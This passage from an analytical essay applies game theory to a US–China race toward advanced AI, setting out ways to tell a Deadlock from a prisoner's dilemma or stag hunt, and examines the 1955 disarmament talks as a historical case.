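Downs, Rocke and Siverson analyse each state's preferences separately before combining them into a game. This helps with an asymmetric Deadlock, where a method that would work with one government may fail with the other. They also consider bluffing, poor intelligence, misread signals and weak control over a state's own forces, all of which can wreck a bargain that both sides want. In Deadlock, fixing these problems would only make it clearer to each side that the other intended to race.

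Unilateral action can still change how much a determined rival builds, though not always in the direction intended. In a footnote example, defences make each of the rival's weapons 10 per cent less effective, so the rival pays about 10 per cent more for the same military effect. If the higher price leads it to buy 10 per cent less effect, it builds as many weapons as before. It builds more if it cuts back by less than that, and fewer if it cuts back by more.

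### Paying the unwilling side

Where only one government prefers the race, the other may be able to compensate it for stopping. If the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning and p is 5 per cent, a joint race is worth 0.95 × 70 − 45 = 21.5 to the United States and 0.95 × (−20) − 45 = −64 to China. A joint halt is worth 0 to both, so it would leave the United States 21.5 worse off and China 64 better off than a race.

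China could therefore use issue linkage, offering a concession on another matter such as trade. If the concession is worth more than 21.5 to the United States and costs China less than 64, both governments prefer restraint with the concession to a joint race. Concessions work best when the receiver values them much more than the giver does.

Linkage is much less promising when both governments are in Deadlock. At even odds and a 1 per cent risk, each would need compensation of about 16, and a payment that satisfied one would make the halt even worse for the other. Even if they found an exchange of concessions that left both more than 16 better off, both would do better still by making that exchange and continuing to race.

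Even in the asymmetric case, the two governments have to agree on what concessions would be enough to secure a halt. Fearon argues that almost every attempt at cooperation starts with a bargaining problem like this, in which both sides prefer several possible deals to no deal but disagree about which is best. Each may hold out for better terms, and neither knows the least that the other would accept. The United States would gain by exaggerating its confidence that it would win the race. A government that already wanted a mutual halt would have a reason to pretend to have Deadlock preferences, so that its rival would offer concessions for a halt it would have accepted without them.

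Fearon also finds that the prospect of a long relationship makes an agreement easier to enforce, because a side that cheats has more to lose. But the same prospect gives each side a reason to bargain harder and delay, because the terms will matter for longer. Delay is especially harmful in an AI race, because the race continues while the governments negotiate.

Suppose they settle on a concession that is worth 40 to the United States and sets China back by 40. Both now do better than in a race, but either would do even better, getting 50, by racing while the other held back. This is true for the United States even if it lost the concession by racing. The concession has turned the Deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma, so inspections, which were useless before, are now essential.

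The model gives a rough estimate of how reliable inspectors would have to be. This assumes that if they catch a breach in time, both countries return to the race at the old odds with no concession, and that if they miss it, the country that cheated races alone and the concession stays in place. For the United States, a breach is worth 21.5 if the inspectors catch it and 90 if they don't, while keeping the bargain is worth 40. Cheating is the better choice unless the inspectors have about a 73 per cent chance of catching it. For a Chinese breach, the figure is about 68 per cent.

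Making a concession in stages would help. Oye gives the example of exchanging thirty billion dollars for a billion barrels of oil, which is safer if the parties divide it into a series of payments and deliveries. A staged concession would give the United States something to lose at every stage, and let China respond to a breach without restarting the whole race. Staging is less valuable to leaders who discount the future heavily, as Oye suggests leaders in their final term tend to do.

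A threat can replace the payment. If China could credibly threaten to impose a loss of more than 21.5 on the United States for continuing to race, the United States would prefer to halt. *Against racing to AGI* presents cooperation as much less dangerous than racing and mentions "carefully crafted deterrence measures" as a possible supplement to it. But a halt obtained by threat would not benefit both sides, because the United States would get 0 instead of the 21.5 it previously expected. The halt would also last only as long as the threat stayed credible.

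### Agreements that leave the race alone

Governments in Deadlock can still sign treaties if they forbid only what neither side wanted to do. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) measure a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They were responding to scholars who had found that states usually keep their treaties with little enforcement and had concluded that enforcement doesn't matter much.

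Downs and colleagues compare judging treaties by their compliance rates to judging a school orchestra by its mistakes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may play as cleanly as before because it has switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, so a high compliance rate may only mean that they choose easy ones.

They put the main arms agreements of the 1970s in this class. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. Both could keep improving their missiles. SALT II required real cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

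A shallow treaty does not prove Deadlock, however. Downs and colleagues explain shallow treaties by the temptation to cheat in a prisoner's dilemma, which grows as the treaty gets deeper. In their illustrative model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A threat to suspend the agreement for two periods can protect a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Two governments that both wanted deep cuts might therefore settle for shallow ones because they couldn't enforce deeper ones.

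Deadlock over a halt also leaves room for agreements that make the race safer. Suppose the two countries could share safety research that cut p from 5 to 2.5 per cent without slowing either of them or changing the odds. If the United States had an 80 per cent chance of winning, the value of the race would rise from 21.5 to about 46 for the United States and from −64 to −42 for China. Both would gain, although the United States would still want to race. Measures that slow a country down are harder to arrange, because each side would be tempted to skip them.

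Agreements to avoid accidents have a similar appeal. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several during the Cold War, including the "Hot Line" Agreement of 1963 and the "Accident Measures" Agreement of 1971, neither of which required either country to stop building weapons. The US–China agreements of 2026 also need to be checked against what each country would have done without them.

Some governments negotiate with no intention of agreeing. Talks can reassure voters and allies, reveal something about a rival's plans, or shift the blame for the race. A government in Deadlock can safely propose a generous limit if it expects the rival to refuse. Archival evidence supports a similar explanation of the 1955 disarmament talks. A government in Deadlock may also demand ever stricter inspections, just as it would if it sincerely feared cheating.

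### What would change the preference

If nobody can compensate the unwilling government for halting, a halt has to wait until that government wants one. Preferences do change, and Downs and colleagues argue that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have led to more cooperation than all enforcement and dispute resolution combined. They add that we know relatively little about how to bring about such changes on purpose.

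In the example with an 80 per cent American chance and a 5 per cent risk, fairly modest changes would be enough to end American Deadlock. The table shows where it ends if only one quantity changes.

| Change | Starting value | Deadlock ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Higher believed risk (p) | 5% | 7.2% |
| Smaller prize for winning (W) | 100 | About 72 |
| Lost lead (chance of winning) | 80% | About 65% |

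Each percentage point added to p lowers the race's value to the United States by 9.7. A serious accident or a persuasive rival might raise a government's estimate of p. Oye notes that American negotiators in the first SALT talks tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction, which holds that neither side will attack if both can retaliate.

Leaders who come to believe in the danger of superintelligence may also come to believe in its rewards. In the discussion below *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, one commenter argues that leaders will take extinction and radical life extension seriously at about the same time, since both follow from taking superintelligence seriously. If p rises to 8 per cent and nothing else changes, the race is worth −7.6 to the United States, which would then prefer a halt. But if the same change of mind also adds 20 to both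 W and L, the race is worth 10.8 and the Deadlock remains.

The essay raises a different possibility, that the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe. If both countries finished building their systems, and each system had an independent 5 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance of at least one escaping would be 9.75 per cent. The race would then be worth about −25 to the United States, even though its estimate of the risk from any one system had not changed.

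A smaller prize makes success less valuable but leaves the possible catastrophe as bad as before. A rival might deliberately shrink the prize, for example by making its nuclear forces and computer networks harder to disable, so that a lead in AI was less likely to become decisive. That would also make defeat less terrible, which works against the effect of the smaller prize. If W and L shrink towards zero in proportion, American Deadlock ends once both have shrunk by about a third.

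When one country loses its lead, its rival's odds of winning rise by as much as its own fall. At a 5 per cent risk, both countries prefer a halt only while America's chance of winning is between about 35 and 65 per cent. If China moved far enough ahead, it would become the side that doesn't want a halt. The best time for a treaty in this example is when the two countries are close and neither overrates its chances.

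A new governing coalition can change the payoffs. It may put less weight on dominance, which lowers W, or fear a disaster more, which makes D more negative. Katzke and Futerman include damage to liberal democracy among the main risks of a race, and a party that shared this concern would value victory less.

Some of the deepest arms treaties, from the late 1980s and early 1990s, came with a change of this kind. They banned a class of missiles, cut conventional forces in Europe and reduced strategic warheads by 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues hesitate to say how deep these treaties were, because the comparison is with arms production under a Soviet political system that no longer exists. A new coalition can also reverse the change, so a treaty may have to survive a later government that would rather race.

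## What evidence would tell the three games apart

Two governments may race in a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma or a Deadlock, so a race is weak evidence of which game they are playing. Bayes' rule can measure how weak that evidence is. It multiplies the probability of each game before the evidence by how likely the evidence would be if the governments were playing that game, then scales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

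Suppose an observer first gives each game a one-in-three chance. Mutual racing is certain in Deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma, and 50 per cent likely in a stag hunt, where governments race only if they distrust each other. After seeing a race, the observer should put the probabilities at 40 per cent for Deadlock, 40 for the prisoner's dilemma and 20 for the stag hunt.

Now suppose one government refuses an offer of verified mutual restraint. The observer thinks a refusal is 90 per cent likely in a Deadlock, 50 per cent in a prisoner's dilemma and 20 per cent in a stag hunt. All these likelihoods are illustrative.

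| | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After a race alone | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| After a refusal alone | 13% | 31% | 56% |
| After both | 7% | 33% | 60% |

The refusal distinguishes Deadlock from the prisoner's dilemma, which the race could not do however long we watched it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, unsafe development is the tempting choice in every round, whether or not the final risk is high enough to end the Deadlock, so a complete record of the players' moves would look the same either way.

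The starting probabilities matter a good deal. An observer who follows Oye's advice to suspect Deadlock first might give it 60 per cent and each of the other two games 20. After a refusal, that observer should raise Deadlock to 79 per cent. An observer who starts with Deadlock at 20 per cent and the other games at 40 each should raise it to only 39.

Even the 50 per cent chance of a race in a stag hunt may be too low. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) describes a world where almost every government likes mutual restraint best, but a few would arm whatever happened. Suppose these few are 1 per cent of all governments, and another 2 per cent are so afraid of being caught unarmed that a 1 per cent risk of facing an armed rival is enough to make them arm. The risk is now 3 per cent, which frightens more governments into arming, and so on. Under certain conditions on how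 preferences vary, every government ends up arming, however rare the aggressive ones are. A race would then be certain in all three games, so observing one would not help tell them apart.

Five other kinds of evidence are more useful. An observer has to look for them in each government separately, because one unwilling government is enough to make a Deadlock.

### Offering a verified halt

The most direct test is to offer a government verifiable mutual restraint. Accepting suggests that it prefers both sides restraining to both racing (CC > DD), and refusing suggests the reverse.

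The answer is much less informative if the inspections are weak. A government that badly wants to stop may refuse because it expects the rival to cheat, and one in Deadlock may accept because it expects to cheat.

Fearon separates the problem of bargaining from that of enforcement. Governments must first agree on one of many possible deals, then make sure everyone keeps to it. Failure at either stage can look like Deadlock even when both governments would gain from restraint.

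If leaders think no deal is enforceable, they have no reason to bargain seriously, and they may sign something vague or not negotiate at all. But leaders who believe the risk of cheating is keeping them from a valuable agreement should be unhappy about it, and Fearon expects them to look for better ways to monitor and enforce one. A government that complains about verification for years and does nothing to improve it is probably refusing a deal for some other reason. Fearon notes that the American military often used monitoring objections to the first SALT agreement as cover for disliking its terms.

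When a deal is enforceable, a side may refuse because it is holding out for the terms it prefers. In one of Fearon's examples, the gain over no deal is 20 per cent larger for the side that gets its way, and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time. With a discount rate of 2 per cent, his formulas give a 37 per cent chance that they are still holding out after five years. So a long record of refusals is compatible with a strong common interest, particularly between patient governments.

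One way to tell the games apart is to change the offer. Better inspections should persuade a government that fears cheating to accept a limit, and better terms should persuade one that is haggling. Neither should persuade a government in Deadlock, although a large enough concession on another issue might. A counter-offer that asks for a higher cap, or for a different way of counting computing power, also suggests that the government would accept some version of the limit. But this evidence is easy to fake, because a government that wants no limit can propose one that its rival is sure to reject.

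Fearon has a more basic objection to asking which two-by-two game governments are in, which is that "mutual restraint" covers many possible deals. Suppose a race is worth 16 to a government, equal limits are worth 0, and limits that preserve its lead are worth 30. An observer who saw the government reject equal limits would diagnose Deadlock, even though the government would accept limits that preserved its lead. That diagnosis is justified only if no version of the limits is better than a race for both sides. An observer can therefore learn far more from several rounds of offers than from one.

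### When the rival stops

A second test is whether a government keeps racing when its rival actually restrains itself. Its choice is evidence of whether it prefers racing alone (DC) to mutual restraint (CC). Continued racing can therefore rule out a stag hunt but not either of the other two games.

If a government stops, that is evidence against Deadlock. It is weaker evidence against a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that expects to deal with its rival many more times may stop to keep the rival's cooperation.

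It matters whether the government believes the rival has stopped. If it suspects a secret programme, it may race out of fear, which would look the same as racing to take advantage. It may also stop for reasons unrelated to the rival, such as running out of money or chips.

A government might occasionally stop while its rival carries on. All three games rank that outcome last for the government that stops, so it would be evidence against all of them unless the stop was a temporary gesture. It would fit the Subversion world of Roussel and colleagues, where a leader that fears catastrophe can pause because it is likely to win anyway.

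### Why words are weak evidence

A government's stated preferences are weak evidence of which game it is playing, even though asking for them seems simpler than waiting for its rival to stop. In all three games, every government wants its rival to restrain itself and will say whatever makes that more likely.

A government in Deadlock gains by claiming that it would stop racing if its rival did, because the rival may slow down and allies may blame the rival for the race. A government that would welcome a halt may feign indifference to get better terms. Suppose 90 per cent of stag hunt governments and 70 per cent of Deadlock governments say they would stop if the other side did. An observer who thought the two games equally likely should respond to that statement by lowering the probability of Deadlock only from 50 to 44 per cent.

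Baliga and Sjöström show that the governments most and least inclined to arm can send the same message. In a simplified version of their model, a "very tough" government always arms, a "normal" one arms only if it is almost sure that its opponent will, and a "fairly tough" one does whatever it expects its opponent to do. Each can send a conciliatory or an aggressive message before deciding. The very tough and normal governments both send the conciliatory message because it gives them the best chance of facing an unarmed opponent. The fairly tough government cares most about matching its opponent's choice, so it sends the aggressive message, which makes the opponent more likely to arm but removes any doubt about what the opponent will do.

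In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the most aggressive and the most peaceful governments both talk peacefully, and only those in between use harsh words. Their historical example of an insincere dove is Hitler, who signed a naval accord with Britain in 1935 without intending to respect it.

Baliga and Sjöström find that if governments that always arm are rare enough, an exchange of messages can reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero. Messages cannot do this in a prisoner's dilemma. If talks with no inspections or penalties ended a race, that would be good evidence that the governments had been in a stag hunt.

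### Private records and conditional policies

A third useful test is to compare private records with public statements, because officials have less reason to pose when they write to each other. Depending on what the officials discuss, the records can help show how they rank DC against CC or DD against CC. The most revealing document would be one in which they considered a halt that the rival was sure to keep and said whether they wanted it.

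Private papers have their own biases. A ministry may exaggerate the enemy's strength to win a larger budget, and an adviser may write what the leader wants to read. The best records also tend to stay secret for decades. The problem is worse for China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* observes that scholars must infer Beijing's intentions from public messaging and successive revisions of its rules, without open hearings like those in Washington.

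Researchers have also asked politicians directly. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, studied preferences in the nuclear arms race using a survey of the United States Senate, people standing in for the Soviet political elite, and a review of both countries' declarations. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, argued that the two superpowers were in a "Perceptual Dilemma", in which each had stag hunt preferences but thought its rival did not. Each liked mutual reductions best and disarming alone least, but believed that the other would most like to arm alone.

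The 1993 evidence included a survey of Australian and Israeli legislators, who estimated what Soviet and American leaders wanted. Their answers show how the superpowers looked to outsiders, which is weaker evidence of what the leaders themselves wanted. Politicians may also misrepresent their views in surveys. Still, the Perceptual Dilemma is a good warning for anyone reading government papers. The papers of a government in such a dilemma would be full of claims that the enemy was bent on winning, and a careless reader could take those claims as proof that the government itself wanted to race.

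A fourth test is whether a government's policy depends on what its rival does. A government that says "We cannot stop because they will not" implies that it would prefer a joint halt to a joint race (CC > DD). One that says "We must lead" gives a reason to race that would still apply if the rival stopped. Either statement may be insincere, so the policy itself is better evidence. Signs that it depends on the rival would include a plan for what to do if the rival stops, or a programme that shrinks when intelligence agencies report that the rival's has shrunk.

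In a stag hunt, a government should race if its rival races and hold back if its rival holds back. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival's restraint alone should not persuade it to hold back, but the prospect of an enforceable deal should make it more willing to. In Deadlock, neither should change its decision to race.

A government in Deadlock may still slow down when its rival does, because it can then keep its lead with less effort. The better test is whether it slows enough to let the rival keep pace. A government can also be mistaken for a Deadlock player when it isn't one. If the rival never stops, a government that would stop in return will look the same as one that wouldn't. And a frightened government may talk about leadership only because it thinks second place is unsafe.

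### Acts that cost something

Because words are cheap, scholars of international relations look for costly signals, which are statements or acts that a government would pay for if it did not mean them, or that it pays for from the start. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies four kinds to AI:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test AI models.
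- Sunk costs are paid at once, for example to build testing facilities.
- Installment costs come later, as with continuing to account for the chips in data centres.
- Reducible costs are paid at once but can be recovered over time, as with investment in AI models that are easier to interpret.

Any of these reveals a preference only if a government with a different preference would be unwilling to copy it. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that trustworthy governments can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones are. Stopping first is an example, because it exposes a government to its worst outcome. A stag hunt government may accept that risk because it gets its best outcome if its rival also stops. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, but they note that there has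 been little empirical work on how states reassure each other.

The prospect of a decisive advantage makes copying much more attractive. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use such an advantage to destroy them. They argue that sunk costs would not work, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from being trusted than a restrained one.

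Suppose that being believed is worth 20 to an honest government and 80 to one that plans to break its word. The honest government would pay up to 20 for a signal, but the dishonest one would pay that too, so the signal wouldn't tell them apart. A deposit of 100 that a government loses only if it breaks its promise works better, because an honest government gets it all back, while a dishonest one would give up 100 to gain 80. Patell and Guest consider escrow arrangements like this among the more promising options, but the deposit has to exceed the gain from cheating. If that gain is control over every rival, there may be no deposit large enough.

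The fifth test is whether a government accepts a sacrifice that makes sense under only one preference ordering. Opening its own data centres to inspectors, or spending heavily on technology to verify a mutual limit, suggests that it prefers joint restraint to a joint race. Giving up something valuable to block a limit that would reliably bind both sides suggests the opposite.

Even when an act requires a sacrifice, a government's reason for it is often unclear. A government may oppose inspectors because it thinks they will spy, or fund research on AI safety because reliable models sell better. Such an act is strong evidence of its preferences only when the other reasons for it are weak.

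### Whose preference counts

All five tests treat a government as having one set of preferences, but a leader, a ministry, a governing coalition and a company may each want something different. Fearon observes that because it is difficult to assign preferences to states, scholars have looked more closely at how such groups shape a leader's choices.

The preferences that matter most for a treaty are those of whoever can block it. A president may want a halt, but a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, so a minority with Deadlock preferences could be enough to stop it. Relying on the president's private papers would then lead to the wrong conclusion. A general's enthusiasm for the race is also weak evidence if the president can overrule him. When a country keeps racing after its leader promised to stop, the explanation may be what Downs and colleagues call a problem of control,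 in which the leader cannot make the rest of the state obey.

CSET points out that private firms lead much of the innovation in AI and that their motives may differ from those of their governments. A firm may want to race because it expects to profit, even if its government would rather both countries stopped, so the firm's plans are weak evidence of what the government wants. The government's response is better evidence, particularly if it could restrain the firm and chooses not to.

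China may not distinguish between American AI companies and the US government. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers consistently treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A company's announcement can therefore convince Beijing that Washington wants to race, whether or not it does.

A government's preferences also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. New officials replace old ones, and the same officials may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Evidence from when a government expected to lose may be a poor guide to what it wants once it expects to win.

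The table gives the expected result of each test for a single government, assuming that both sides can verify the limit and that the government knows what its rival is doing.

| Test | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer to an offer of verifiable mutual restraint** (DD against CC) | Accepts, or haggles over terms | Accepts if cheating would bring a penalty, or haggles over terms | Refuses on any terms, unless paid on another issue |
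| **Conduct when the rival restrains** (DC against CC) | Stops too | Races, unless it fears losing future cooperation | Races |
| **Private records** (either comparison) | Officials want a joint halt and fear that the rival will not stop | Officials want a joint halt but would cheat if they could | Officials prefer the race even to a halt that the rival would keep |
| **What policy depends on** (either comparison) | The rival's conduct | The prospect of an enforceable deal | Neither |
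| **Costly acts** (either comparison) | Takes risks to reassure the rival | Pays for inspections and penalties that bind both | Pays to block limits that would bind both |

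## The disarmament talks of 1955: an apparent dilemma that the archives showed to be a Deadlock

In May 1955, the Soviet Union accepted much of a disarmament plan that Western governments had been urging on it. Four months later, the United States stopped supporting the plan. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, used declassified American papers to argue that the United States had not wanted an agreement. That would make the game a Deadlock, although the failure had looked like mistrust between two rivals who would both have gained from a treaty.

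### The offer and the withdrawal

The talks took place in a subcommittee of the United Nations Disarmament Commission, made up of the United States, Britain, France, Canada and the Soviet Union. After a first round in 1954, the subcommittee met again in London on 25 February 1955. The four Western members proposed a timetable for disarmament on 8 March and principles for cutting conventional forces on 12 March, but the Soviet Union accepted neither. Britain and France then offered more detailed terms. Under these terms, the United States, the Soviet Union and China would each keep between 1 and 1.5 million troops, and Britain and France 650,000 each. A ban on nuclear weapons would begin after three-quarters of the conventional cuts had been made.

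In their proposal of 10 May, the Soviets adopted these ceilings and the three-quarters rule. They also offered to let international inspectors watch ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields for signs of a surprise attack. Washington liked other parts less, including an early end to nuclear tests and the closure of foreign bases. The Soviets also conceded that inspectors could not rule out secret production of nuclear weapons. Even so, Evangelista judges that the two sides were close to agreement on the main terms.

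In the first American response, James Wadsworth, the deputy representative, welcomed the Soviet acceptance of so many Western ideas. He made a formal statement on 18 May, the day the subcommittee adjourned. In July, President Eisenhower met the Soviet leaders at Geneva and proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would give the other blueprints of its military sites and let it take aerial photographs. When the subcommittee met again in New York, the American delegate stated on 6 September that the United States was placing a reservation on all its pre-Geneva positions on levels of arms. This withdrew American support from the ceilings that Moscow had accepted in May.

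### Why it could pass for a prisoner's dilemma

Both governments had publicly endorsed similar treaties, so both seemed to prefer mutual restraint to an arms race (CC > DD). They argued about inspection, as two governments would if each feared being the only one to disarm. The usual advice in a prisoner's dilemma is to play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move, so a large Soviet concession should have brought an American one. When it didn't, an observer could still attribute this to fear of cheating or a wish for better terms.

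The public record could not show whether the United States would have wanted a treaty that the Soviet Union was sure to keep. Internal papers might, if officials had discussed the question among themselves. Evangelista relies mainly on three documents from June 1955, all written after the Soviet offer had made an agreement a real possibility:

- a memorandum of 16 June from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense
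- a memorandum of 28 June from Wilson to Eisenhower
- the record of a meeting of the National Security Council on 30 June.

He reads them as showing that the United States did not favour an agreement. Eisenhower certainly knew the Pentagon's views before the council met. According to the Office of the Historian's *Review of Basic Disarmament Policy*, a handwritten note on Wilson's memorandum records that an aide told Eisenhower its contents on 29 June.

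In 1982 the Reagan administration refused to declassify much of Wilson's memorandum, including the passages that Evangelista quotes. The government released the full text in July 1989, after Evangelista asked for a review. The theorists who recommended tit-for-tat for arms control in the mid-1980s therefore could not have read the withheld passages.

### A government divided

The Pentagon's opposition predated the Soviet offer. In a June 1954 memorandum, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) repeated their view that any agreement they could realistically expect from Moscow would seriously harm American security.

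Officials from the State Department, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission argued about this on 4 January 1955. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 4, 1955* (1955) records that Robert Bowie, the State Department's head of policy planning, began with a Defense paper's central claim that no disarmament would serve American security for the foreseeable future.

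Defense officials gave several reasons against disarmament. Robert Anderson, Wilson's deputy, expected the United States to keep a treaty more faithfully than the Soviet Union would. He also said that disarmament would destroy American industry's ability to switch quickly to making weapons, while a totalitarian state could rearm more easily. General Herbert Loper argued that nobody could fully account for the nuclear material already produced, so no inspection system could guarantee that all the bombs were gone.

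Another official asked whether the committee agreed with Loper's paper that the American plan should be "most unacceptable to the Soviet Union". Wilson rejected the idea and said he wanted a fair plan that both countries could accept. Everyone then agreed to make an honest effort. But Loper explained that the armed services thought no disarmament plan would serve the American interest unless Soviet intentions changed fundamentally.

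The Defense Department also had a reason to dislike a nuclear ban even if the Soviet Union complied with it. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1955-1956* (Condit, 1992) describes how Eisenhower's "New Look" strategy relied on nuclear retaliation so that the country could afford its defence over many years. A ban would have removed the weapons the strategy depended on. General Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, thought massive retaliation inadequate and fought the Army cuts that came with it, but Eisenhower did not reappoint him, and he retired on the day of the June council meeting. Eisenhower kept Admiral Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and General Twining of the Air Force, who both supported the strategy.

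Harold Stassen led the other side of the argument. Eisenhower appointed him special assistant for disarmament on 19 March, during the London talks, and he presented his first report to the National Security Council on 26 May. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) shows that he wanted a different agreement from the one under negotiation. He recommended that the United States stop proposing to eliminate nuclear weapons. Instead, the United States and the Soviet Union would level off their means of delivering them and accept inspections to warn of a surprise attack. This first phase would last five or perhaps ten years, during which the United States would keep what Stassen called its great nuclear capability.

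Only 16 days after the Soviet proposal, Stassen, the administration's leading advocate of disarmament, had rejected the proposal's central bargain of conventional cuts followed by a nuclear ban. Eisenhower largely agreed with him that a ban was unlikely to remove the danger. Stassen then announced the American reservation at the September talks.

The reservation was less of a reversal than it appeared, because the US government had doubted its public position before the 1955 talks began. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) covers a meeting on 10 February, 15 days before the subcommittee met again in London. The State Department had just concluded that the basic principles of American disarmament policy needed to change. The council ordered a review but decided to keep supporting the existing positions in public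 until it was complete. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, predicted that the London talks would be largely a "cold war exercise" and assured the council that the delegation would not have to reveal a firm position. The Soviet Union then accepted many of the terms that the United States was reconsidering.

### Coalitions or misperceptions

Evangelista concludes that divisions inside the American government explain the talks' failure better than leaders' misperceptions do. Tit-for-tat treats each country as a single player with one set of preferences, so it leaves out pressure from domestic groups to keep arming. That pressure can make a government refuse a treaty that some of its own officials want.

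The February meeting is an example of this pressure. The State Department brought a draft position for London, and the council changed it to accommodate the Defense Department before approving it. Stassen faced a similar obstacle. According to the Eisenhower Library, his studies could become policy only if the National Security Council agreed and the president approved, so he needed to win over the departments that opposed him or persuade Eisenhower to overrule them. He was still trying the following January. *The Illusion of Progress, 1956*, a chapter on Stassen's work, recounts that he saw his new proposals as a compromise, while Dulles and the Joint Chiefs complained that they could find no sign of one.

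In January, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles doubted that the United States could agree on a disarmament plan with a powerful country it did not trust. But in February he told the council that doing nothing was riskier than ever before. Defense officials shared his distrust of Moscow but drew the opposite conclusion, so distrust alone cannot explain what each department wanted.

Coalitions also affected how each side read the other. Evangelista notes that Soviet supporters of arms control often had to tell critics at home that their country was strong enough to negotiate safely. Some Western analysts took these claims literally and thought Moscow was confident of its strength, although the nuclear balance then heavily favoured the West.

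### Mistrust, inspection and Soviet motives

In a 1987 article that Evangelista disputes, Deborah Larson gives mistrust a larger role. Leaders who expect bad faith tend to dismiss a rival's concessions as tricks. GRIT is a strategy for overcoming this mistrust through a series of unilateral concessions, which a state continues for a while even if the other side does not respond. Larson argues that Soviet concessions of this kind helped produce the Austrian State Treaty, which ended the occupation of Austria.

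In January 1955, Loper had listed a treaty on Austria among several agreements that would reveal Soviet intentions more easily than disarmament could. The Soviet Union signed the Austrian State Treaty on 15 May, yet on Evangelista's reading the Pentagon still opposed a disarmament agreement in June. This is some evidence that mistrust does not fully explain the Pentagon's opposition. But Loper had also listed German unification and free trade, and Moscow had not changed its position on either.

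American officials had reasons to doubt Soviet sincerity. At Geneva, Khrushchev told Eisenhower that the president's aerial inspection plan was impractical and mainly propaganda, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). The Soviets declined aerial inspection again the following February. But Soviet motives don't show what the United States wanted. If Moscow was bluffing, Washington could have refused because it expected to be cheated, or because it preferred the arms race anyway.

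Inspection is the most serious difficulty for Evangelista's reading, because a refusal shows Deadlock only if the government would also have refused a treaty with reliable inspection. Suppose, for illustration, that a government assigns a value of 20 to a treaty that both sides keep, 10 to an arms race, and −50 to disarming while its rival cheats. It prefers mutual restraint to the race, so it is not in Deadlock, but it would still refuse a treaty if it saw more than about a 14 per cent chance of undetected cheating.

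In February, Eisenhower told the council that if someone could show him a foolproof way to abolish nuclear weapons, he would accept it "right this minute", even without conventional cuts. He had earlier reasoned that, once nuclear weapons were gone, American industrial strength would deter a general war or help to win it. But he had since become convinced that no foolproof system was possible, and had gone back to linking nuclear and conventional disarmament. His private statement bears almost directly on whether he preferred mutual disarmament to both sides staying armed, and it suggests that he did, contrary to Deadlock.

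The council's decision of 30 June also complicates the verdict of Deadlock. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* quotes the council's instruction that the United States should "actively seek" a system for regulating arms. An internal order is better evidence than a speech, though this one did not commit the government to any particular limit. Stassen's own conditions were strict. In January 1956, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 274th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956), he said that having no agreement would be better than having one that failed to open up the Soviet Union.

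### What the documents settle

The documents are strong evidence that the United States did not want the agreement within reach in May 1955. The Pentagon opposed it, Stassen wanted a different one, and Eisenhower no longer believed in a nuclear ban. An observer who took the talks for a prisoner's dilemma and recommended more Soviet concessions on the same terms would have misunderstood the problem.

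The archives are weaker evidence that the United States preferred the race to every possible agreement. Stassen's plan would have left the American nuclear lead in place, and a government can be in Deadlock over equal limits but willing to accept limits that favour it. Eisenhower was also thinking about bargaining. In May he worried that if the Russians learned what the Americans were considering, they would treat it as a minimum and press for more.

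The Defense Department came closest to Deadlock preferences, because it set a condition that no treaty could meet. The armed services required a basic change in Soviet intentions, which better inspectors could not have brought about, though they might have persuaded Eisenhower. But Loper thought that disarmament would follow almost as a matter of course if the Soviet Union did change, so the services were rejecting a treaty with the Soviet Union as they perceived it, and perhaps not mutual restraint in general.

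Eisenhower's preference matters most because he made the major decisions on arms control, but the record of it is incomplete. When Evangelista wrote, the government was still withholding part of what the president had said at the 30 June meeting.

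## The Soviet biological weapons programme after 1972: racing against a rival that had stopped

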